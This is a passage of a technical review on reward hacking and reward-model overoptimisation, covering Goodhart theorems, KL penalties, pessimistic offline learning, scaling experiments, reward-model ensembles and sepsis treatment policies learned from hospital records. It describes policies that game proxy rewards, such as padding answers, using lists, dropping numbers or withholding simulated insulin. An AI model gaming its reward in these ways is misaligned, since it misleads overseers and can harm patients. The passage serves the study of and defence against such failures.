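Choosing the option with the highest score favours options that the model overrates, even when it is equally unreliable about all of them. Let the proxy score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error, and let both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average:

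$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better option.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar bell shape but many more extreme values. The true value follows the same normal distribution in both cases.

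| Score | Expected true value, normal error (SD 1) | Normal error (SD 1.73) | Heavy-tailed error (SD 1.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an option that scores 20 is worth less on average than one that scores 4. True values near 20 are so rare that a score of 20 is far more likely to come from an extreme error. The last two columns hardly differ at a score of 4, so a test on ordinary options could easily miss the difference.

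Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the designers raise the minimum score $t$ that they accept, the average true value of the accepted options returns to that of an option picked at random:

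$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential curve and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

The positive result requires the error to be independent of quality, not just to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores very good and very bad options exactly but adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 to those within 1 of the average. Nearly every option scoring above 6 is then a mediocre one with a large positive error. Expert judgement may have a similar pattern, since the HealthBench physicians disagreed mainly on borderline responses.

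### How a KL penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty, the brake on how far a policy moves, can fail if the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail. For any target reward $M$ and any KL limit $\epsilon > 0$, there is a policy with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] > M \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) < \epsilon$$

Such a policy almost always acts like the starting policy but occasionally picks an option with a very high score. With the t distribution from the table, picking options that score above 100 in one case out of a hundred raises the average reward by 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.081. Picking options that score above 10,000 in one case out of ten thousand gives the same gain at a KL divergence of only 0.0017. If rewards followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a gain of 1.5 would require a KL divergence of at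 least 0.375.

If the true value has a light tail, it can barely rise while the KL divergence is this small, so almost all of the gain in learned reward is error. The penalty stays small because KL divergence averages over everything the policy does, whereas the coverage ratio $C$ depends on the most extreme change and is about 90 million in the last example.

The proof for policies that act in several steps assumes that each action has a predictable effect and that the reward depends only on the final result. These assumptions fit a chatbot adding words to a text, but not a doctor treating a patient, because the patient's response to a dose is uncertain. A treatment policy that chooses an unusual dose therefore can't guarantee an unusually good recovery.

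Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens towards zero. In the normal example, a penalty of strength $\beta$ raises the true value by $1/\beta$, which is half the proxy's gain of $2/\beta$.

A small KL divergence limits how much the average error can rise, even without independence, provided the error has a light tail. For a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the rise is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a KL divergence of 0.02, the limit is 0.2, so if the average proxy reward rises by 0.28, the average true reward rises by at least 0.08.

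Designers can also limit optimisation by sampling a few options from the starting policy and taking the one with the highest score. With four samples, no option becomes more than four times as likely as before, so the average size of the error can at most quadruple, even if the error distribution has a heavy tail.

Another remedy is to limit how high or low the reward can go. Kwa and colleagues warn that this works badly when the real stakes are extreme. In their example, a stock-trading program would learn to ignore huge gains and losses. A capped medical reward could similarly score a death as only slightly worse than a long hospital stay.

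### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe however hard a policy optimises them. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

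In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

Very few proxies remain unhackable once policies can act at random. Suppose three treatment protocols have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. The order is right, so choosing the highest-scoring protocol is safe. Giving half the patients the worst protocol and half the best averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching everyone to the middle protocol raises the proxy to 2 but lowers the true value to 1. Preventing such reversals requires the right gaps between scores as well as the right order, and the gaps often can't be inferred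 from comparisons.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards scores every policy equally. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward for each step that depends only on the state and action. It still holds if designers consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

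The positive result applies to any finite list of policies, such as a hospital's five written protocols, in which at least two policies lead to different behaviour. For any such list, there is a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly, for example because it treats two policies as equal. However, the theorem doesn't show that a reward model learned from comparisons will be one of these proxies.

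Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small, and includes policies that training would probably never find. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition that counts only policies that do worse than the one the designers started from.

### What pessimism guarantees

The regret bound above includes $C(\hat\pi)$, and nobody knows in advance which policy training will pick, so the data would need to cover every policy training might pick. Pessimism removes this requirement by scoring each option at the low end of its plausible range.

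Suppose hundreds of patients received drug A, with an estimated benefit between 0.55 and 0.65, and a handful received drug B, with an estimated benefit between 0.30 and 1.30. Ordinary optimisation compares the midpoints, 0.60 and 0.80, and picks B, while pessimistic optimisation compares the low ends, 0.55 and 0.30, and picks A. If the ranges are correct, the loss from choosing pessimistically is at most the distance between the best option's true value and the low end of its range. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, a poor estimate of another option no longer weakens the guarantee.

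*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this idea to comparisons of trajectories, so that the data need to cover only one good policy. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) argue that earlier methods of this kind require too much computation to be practical. Their method replaces the explicit ranges with a game between the policy and a model trained to lower the policy's estimated value, and it still has a guarantee.

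Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a similar guarantee with a method that works in rounds. In each round, the program looks for step rewards that fit the experts' comparisons, and estimates of future reward that fit the records, while making the current policy look as poor as possible relative to what the clinicians did. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still look good. With $n$ compared pairs and $H$ steps per stay, the main part of the bound on regret is

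$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\alpha}}\; H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The coverage condition is that $C(\pi^*)$ must be finite. Four times as many pairs halve the bound, while a $C$ four times as large doubles it.

The theorem assumes that experts follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparing stays by the sum of their true step rewards, each between 0 and 1. The recorded clinicians must all follow one fixed rule that depends only on the recorded state, and the two stays in each pair must be independent samples of their practice. The program's family of reward models must include the true reward, and its estimates of future reward must be flexible enough.

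The constant $\alpha$ depends on how strongly the experts' choices respond to differences in total reward. It is small when totals can differ widely, because the size of a gap is hard to infer from near-unanimous answers. For a three-day stay with 18 four-hour steps and the standard logistic curve, $1/\alpha$ is about 130 million, and the number of pairs the bound requires grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Even with the most favourable curve, $1/\alpha$ is about 1,500. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle, but doesn't give a hospital a realistic sample size.

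The assumption that rewards add up also matters. Ren and Xie consider a goal that is met only if every step of a stay succeeds, as when one serious error is fatal. They prove that even with good coverage and recorded outcomes, the number of stays a program needs can double with each extra step. In the worst case, getting within 12.5 percentage points of the best success rate takes more than 65,000 stays with 18 steps and more than 268 million with 30.

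*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies pessimism to both the reward and the predicted effects of actions, and its guarantee requires well-calibrated uncertainty ranges for both. A bias shared by the experts breaks this condition, because more data narrows the range around the wrong value. If the experts' answers misstate the value of each stay by up to 0.25 in either direction, even a policy that maximises the implied score can fall 0.5 short of the best one.

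### Doses that clinicians never tried

Suppose the best policy would give a certain dose to patients with failing kidneys, but no clinician in the records gave it to such a patient. Then $C(\pi^*)$ is infinite, and Ren and Xie's theorem doesn't guarantee a result close to the best. If clinicians gave the dose to 2% of these patients and the best policy would give it to all of them, $C(\pi^*)$ is at least 50, provided the policy doesn't make such patients rarer.

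The proof also works when the program is compared with a policy other than the best one. Given enough data, a pessimistic program can therefore do nearly as well as the best policy that stays within recorded practice. It will tend to avoid the untried dose, which protects patients if clinicians avoided it because it is dangerous. If they avoided it out of habit and it would have helped, patients will continue to miss that benefit. No number of expert comparisons of existing stays can distinguish between these cases.

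Describing patients in more detail makes coverage worse. A dose may be common in sepsis overall but absent among 80-year-olds with failing kidneys and high lactate. With enough measurements, every patient is unique. But the theorem also requires that the clinicians' choices depended only on the recorded state, which is less plausible when measurements are left out.

In practice, a reward model fills the gaps by treating similar patients and doses as having similar rewards. Ren and Xie note that theorists can similarly relax the coverage condition by checking only the differences that the chosen family of models can represent. For example, if the reward changes linearly with dose, data from patients who received 1 and 3 units are enough to work out the reward for 2. They are also enough for 10, but only if the relationship stays linear up to that dose. This can't be confirmed from the records,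 and a drug that helps at 3 units may be toxic at 10.

### What remains to be measured

To check whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models for chatbots. One model's rewards looked roughly normal on random text. The other's looked roughly normal on text written by a chatbot but were harder to classify on random text. The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Replacing 1% of answers with the highest-reward example they found would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

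This is some evidence against the catastrophic case, but light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light tails also don't rule out ordinary overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues measured in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this overoptimisation probably happens because the errors depend on the true value, which violates an assumption of their positive result.

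Coverage may be the harder condition to meet. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) argues that, for language models, a related coverage measure "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". A hospital can estimate how often its clinicians gave a dose to a particular kind of patient, but the estimate depends on how narrowly the hospital defines each kind.

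The theorems also don't predict how much a particular policy will lose. The regret bounds describe the worst case, and Skalse and colleagues' result shows that a harmful change exists, but not how likely training is to find it or how much harm it would do.

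## Simulations in which the true goal is known

To measure how much a policy loses by pursuing a proxy, researchers need a numerical score for the true goal, which no hospital has. In a simulation, they can choose a reward function to serve as the true goal and use it in place of the expert. In each pair of options, the one with the higher reward is labelled as preferred. The researchers train a second model, the proxy, on these preferences alone. They then optimise a policy on the proxy and track the policy's score under both the proxy and the chosen reward.

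Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" expert was a reward model for chatbot answers with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which they used to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores so that 1 is one standard deviation.

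They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy generated $n$ answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. This gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

### How the gain rises and falls

With both methods the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score well:

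$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. The gold score peaks at

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Small overshoots lose little of the gain, however. On the best-of-n curve, going 20% past the peak in $d$ reduces the gain by only 4%.

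Gao and colleagues chose these curves by trying several formulas on the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 on new pairs, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693.

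A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it performed better at the start. But both peaked at about the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

The averages hide a good deal of variation between questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

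| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The experiment was meant to catch mistakes like the tornado. In the last row, the gold model makes a different mistake by scoring the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer. The "true" goal in this simulation is itself a reward model with its own errors, so the losses are measured relative to that model.

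Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can slow the growth of true value but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers that no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

The gold model in the original experiment always picked the answer it scored higher, so the experiment can't show how inconsistent experts affect the curve. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling the labels with probabilities based on the scores, saw noisier results and went back to perfect labels.

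### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4 instead of a gold model to judge how often the trained policy's answers beat the reference answers. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training changed the results at each KL divergence but didn't stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

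How the peak depends on the number of comparisons remained unclear until recently, because Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In their model, the average gain can't exceed

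$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If $p$ is 1% and there are 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3 and the limit is 3.3 standard deviations. Letting the policy move further than a KL divergence of 5.3 doesn't raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the limit is 4.5 standard deviations. The KL divergence that designers allow from the starting policy should therefore grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

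The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. Real rewards are correlated, since a doctor's opinion of one dose helps predict their opinion of the next dose up. Real rewards may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The first two curves give similar predictions within the tested range but very different ones beyond it. Repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 150 million comparisons on the $\log M$ curve and 1.2 billion on the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve.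 For the two larger proxies, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted clearly better.

Either way, returns diminish quickly, but the experiment increased the number of comparisons and the variety of questions together. Every question contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two questions and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement must come from seeing more kinds of question. A hospital therefore can't use this curve to decide whether to collect more comparisons per patient type or cover more patient types.

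Aouad and colleagues also had the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Gao and colleagues had not done. This changed 33.6% of the labels. They found the same slow growth, with a slightly looser fit. However, they never trained a policy and instead selected or reweighted answers that the starting policy had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can lead to answers that the starting policy would almost never produce.

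### Features that accompany success

A proxy can also go wrong by learning a feature that tends to accompany success without causing it. Suppose nurses draw blood less often once a patient is recovering. Experts comparing completed hospital stays will mostly prefer those with fewer blood tests, and a reward model could predict their choices well by counting the tests. If the policy also decides when to order tests, it can raise its score by ordering none.

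Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied reward learning from preferences in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons with very little error, yet policies trained on them did poorly on the true reward. Irrelevant features, noise in the answers and missing information about the state could each make the problem worse. When policies failed, training had driven them into situations that the comparisons hadn't covered, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

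All three conditions are common in hospitals. Hospital records contain many measurements that follow recovery without causing it, doctors' answers are noisy, and much of what a doctor sees at the bedside is never recorded. High accuracy on new comparisons of recorded stays would not rule out the blood-test mistake.

### Simulated insulin and simulated lockdowns

Two medical simulations show how a policy exploits a faulty reward when its decisions affect patients over time. In both, the researchers wrote the proxy reward by hand rather than learning it from expert comparisons, so the results don't show how much a reward learned that way would differ from the true one.

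In the glucose task in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan), a policy sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is based on the patient's health risk from high or low blood sugar. The proxy prioritises reducing the cost of treatment, so a policy can do well on it by withholding insulin that the patient needs. In the paper's epidemic task, a policy decides how strictly to restrict public life. The proxy covers health and the economy but omits the political damage from the restrictions, which the true reward includes. In both tasks, optimising the proxy without a safeguard led to a lower true reward than the starting policy achieved.

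These proxies initially correlated with the true reward on the states and actions of the starting policy, which *Correlated Proxies* requires in its definition of reward hacking. The correlation breaks down when optimisation changes which states and actions occur. An administrator who checked the insulin proxy against existing records could find that it tracks health fairly well and wrongly conclude that it is safe to optimise.

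*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had earlier used both simulators, along with a traffic simulation and an Atari game, to test whether better optimisers do more damage. More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. This is in tension with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy overoptimised no more than a smaller one. However, they compared only two policy sizes on one kind of task, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and a sudden drop could still occur in policies larger than those tested. A hospital that replaces its policy with a stronger one should therefore repeat its safety tests even if the reward model stays the same.

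### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons make partly different mistakes, so researchers can train several and distrust scores that differ between models. Suppose five models score one dose at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0, and all five score another dose at 2.2. A single outlier gives the first dose the higher mean, 2.76. A policy that uses the lowest score for each dose compares 1.8 with 2.2 and picks the second. Subtracting half the variance from each mean also favors the second dose, by 2.2 to 1.44.

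Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a smaller version of Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the main proxies had 44 million. In half of the experiments, they mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data.

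In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with perfect labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. Neither cautious rule showed overoptimisation, even when choosing among 12,500 answers, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

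In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. Because the true reward was unknown, they judged the policies with a larger reward model and a separate language model, PaLM 2. They compared ensembles whose members all started from one pretrained language model with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately, which takes far more compute.

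For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest proxies all predicted new human choices with about 71% accuracy, but two proxies with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy on 85.3% of posts with a single proxy, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell for many policies trained on single proxies, and much more rarely for those trained on separately pretrained ensembles.

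All of the ensembles failed where their members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the raters had shown no preference for them, but the reward models still scored them highly. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided numerical errors.

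Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles notice uncertainty near the cases they learned from but underestimate it far away, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In symbols, member $i$ gives an option the score

$$r_i = V + s + e_i$$

where $V$ is the true value, $s$ an error that all members share and $e_i$ the member's own error. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the $e_i$ part to a fifth if these errors are independent. It leaves $s$ as it was, and disagreement between members gives no hint of $s$. A bonus that experts give to thorough notes would be part of $s$, since every member learns it from the same answers.

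The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Randomly wrong labels mainly cause the members of an ensemble to make different errors, which the ensemble handles well. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, and their comparisons reflected any biases the raters had. Their result is the better guide to what a hospital could expect.

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, which also causes a problem for ensembles that use the lowest of their members' scores. If one member scores every option for some patient ten points lower than the others do, the lowest score is always that member's and the rest have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

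Ensembles that need less computation share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions with one shared network and several small output layers, and others that average the members' parameters into a single model. Both lose some of the independence that made separate pretraining work.

### Penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping in their experiments. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that other training settings might give a different result.

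Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the score. A strong penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, so it is better to make the reward model more reliable first and use the penalty for any overoptimisation that remains.

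*Correlated Proxies* argues for a penalty that compares how often each state and action occurs over a whole run, instead of the usual penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which reacts more strongly to rare extremes. In a hospital, a slightly lower dose at every step could bring many patients into a condition that hardly appears in the records. This would barely affect a penalty on actions but would raise one on states. In the paper's experiments, which included the two medical tasks, the new penalty limited reward hacking better than the usual one. It requires an estimate of where the new policy would take patients, which is hard to get outside a simulator.

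Early stopping requires no extra training, but someone has to notice the peak, and in practice there is no gold score to watch. A second reward model can be used instead, but it can fail to detect the decline if it learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found that evaluation with PaLM 2 showed declines that did not appear in the larger reward model's scores. A hospital that relied on such a model to decide when to stop could therefore stop too late. It should use a check based on different evidence, such as judgments from another hospital's doctors.

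### Asking again, and asking about the right cases

Designers can also collect new comparisons of what the policy now does, as Christiano and colleagues did in their original method. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

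The peak then lies $k$ times as far out and is $k$ times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best possible gain. Gao and colleagues derived this result without running the experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Fresh comparisons also do not reduce the error that $\alpha$ already reflects, such as effort wasted on noise.

Experts' time limits how many fresh comparisons designers can collect. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, try to spend it where the reward model and the starting policy conflict. For each answer $y$ to a question $x$ they calculate

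$$\text{conflict}(x,y) = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

where the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from a sample of answers to the same question. An answer whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log probability is 1.5 below average has a conflict of 3.5. A second measure compares two rankings of the sampled answers, one by reward and one by probability, and counts the pairs that they put in opposite orders. People then judge the answers with the most conflict, and the designers retrain the reward model and the policy.

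High conflict can mean that the policy can learn something useful from the reward model, or that the reward model is wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a reward model trained without any cases of environmental harm gave a high score to advice on hiding toxic waste. They send both kinds of case to people instead of trying to separate them automatically. They report that in two tasks, a small number of people's answers on these cases improved the trained policy even when the original reward model was biased.

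The method assumes that agreement between the policy and the reward model is safe because the starting policy is already good, which is harder to accept in medicine. If a treatment policy starts by imitating doctors and the reward model learned from the same doctors' comparisons, the two would agree about any habit those doctors share. The conflict score would then be low for the mistakes that are hardest to see, and no expert would get a question about them.

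### Making the reward model itself more consistent

A reward model can also be inconsistent even when the experts are consistent. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested this with pairs of similar questions that have different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. The reward model should score each answer higher with its own question than with the other. Standard reward models with 7 billion parameters picked the right answer to a question 53.6% of the time and the right question for an answer 49.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, scored about 82% on both tasks.

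Two simple changes helped a little: replacing words in the training answers with synonyms, and averaging an answer's score with those of very similar training examples. Together they raised the figures to 57.3% and 54.1%. Shen and colleagues then trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a more consistent one, and people found the second chatbot's answers more useful. The more consistent model had been trained on examples in the test's format, so its advantage may come partly from that extra kind of data. In medicine, a reward model that can't match answers to questions might also give a high score to a treatment plan that suits a different patient.

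Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether earlier remedies still work when the questions change. They fitted proxies to one collection of comparisons, optimised on questions from another, and scored the results with a separate gold model. One remedy, which trains the reward model to write text as well as to score it, raised the gold score in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-n sampling. Another, which separates quality from length, did the reverse. Both had looked promising when the training and test questions came from the same source.

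The researchers' own remedy adds ratings of several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, to the usual comparisons. One network learns both tasks, using the same internal description of each answer. It reached higher gold scores than the other methods with both kinds of optimisation. When the researchers instead used a separate network for each task and averaged the two scores, best-of-n results were worse than with an ordinary reward model, because the network that rated separate qualities had too little data and was weak. Asking doctors to rate kidney function and ventilator time separately might help in the same way, if the ratings are good enough.

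### What a synthetic expert leaves out

A gold model applies one goal the same way every time, whereas experts can differ in how they weigh kidney damage, and the eye doctors' standards drifted over nine years. Researchers can add noise, but the randomly wrong labels that Coste and colleagues used average out over many judgements, unlike a bias that experts share. The Bradley–Terry noise that Aouad and colleagues used also averages out, though it is more realistic in that it mostly affects close pairs.

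The proxy in these experiments also has the unusual advantage of receiving the same text as the gold model, so it has all the information that determines the answer. A doctor may prefer one treatment because of how the patient looked, or because of an unease he or she can't put into words. If the record doesn't contain the reason, a larger reward model can't recover it, so the finding that larger proxies do better may apply only partly to real experts.

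Gao and colleagues measure the gap between the reward model and the labels. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which optimisation can also exploit. This is the experiment's largest omission. An anaesthetist creates such a gap by judging good care to be bad because the patient was harmed. In a simulation the labels are correct by definition, so this gap is zero.

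These omissions suggest that real losses could be larger than the simulated ones, but other features of the experiments suggest they could be smaller. Many of the proxies were tiny, and most of the experiments never collected new comparisons. The glucose and epidemic simulations include people who fall ill but no experts, while the chatbot simulations include a synthetic expert but no patients. A more informative test would pair a simulated patient with several gold experts who have different priorities, give those experts information that the reward model lacks, and have some of them judge by the outcome.

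## Treatment policies learned from patient records

Hospital records come from real patients and doctors but contain no pairwise preferences, because intensive-care doctors aren't asked to judge which of two patients had the better stay. Tan and colleagues instead derived preferences from discharge summaries, which doctors already write to describe why a patient came to hospital, how treatment went and how the stay ended. In their sepsis study, they scored the summaries, used the scores to form preference pairs, trained a reward model on those pairs and used the model to learn a treatment policy. They call the method Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR).

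The records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. After exclusions, 25,370 stays remained, and 15% of these patients died in hospital. Each record runs from 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to at most 48 hours after it. Each four-hour step contains 48 measurements and one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

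### Scores first, pairs afterwards

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary along with a few facts such as the patient's SOFA score at the start, and gave the stay one of five scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, perhaps avoidably |
| 2 | Died after a long or inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
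| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much information the summary contains about sepsis treatment. A program then paired stays with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring stay in each pair as preferred.

So neither a clinician nor the language model compared two stays; the model was instructed to score each case on its own. Comparisons help mainly by cancelling differences in strictness between judges, and there were none here because one model scored every stay. But preferences derived from scores can't form a cycle, so these pairs can't be used to test whether a single number per stay is enough. Two stays with the same score also yield no pair, even if a doctor would easily prefer one of them.

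Tan and colleagues chose this design because collecting comparisons from clinicians is expensive and hard to scale. The main alternative, inferring a goal from what doctors did, assumes that the doctors acted almost optimally. Tan and colleagues chose five scores to balance detail and reliability.

The scale mixes two questions that earlier sections kept apart. Scores 3 to 5 mostly describe how the patient fared, while the difference between 1 and 2 depends partly on whether anyone could have prevented the death. A slow, inevitable death therefore counts as better than a sudden one. The pairs also aren't matched for severity, so many of them provide little information about either patient's treatment.

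### What a kappa of 0.91 means here

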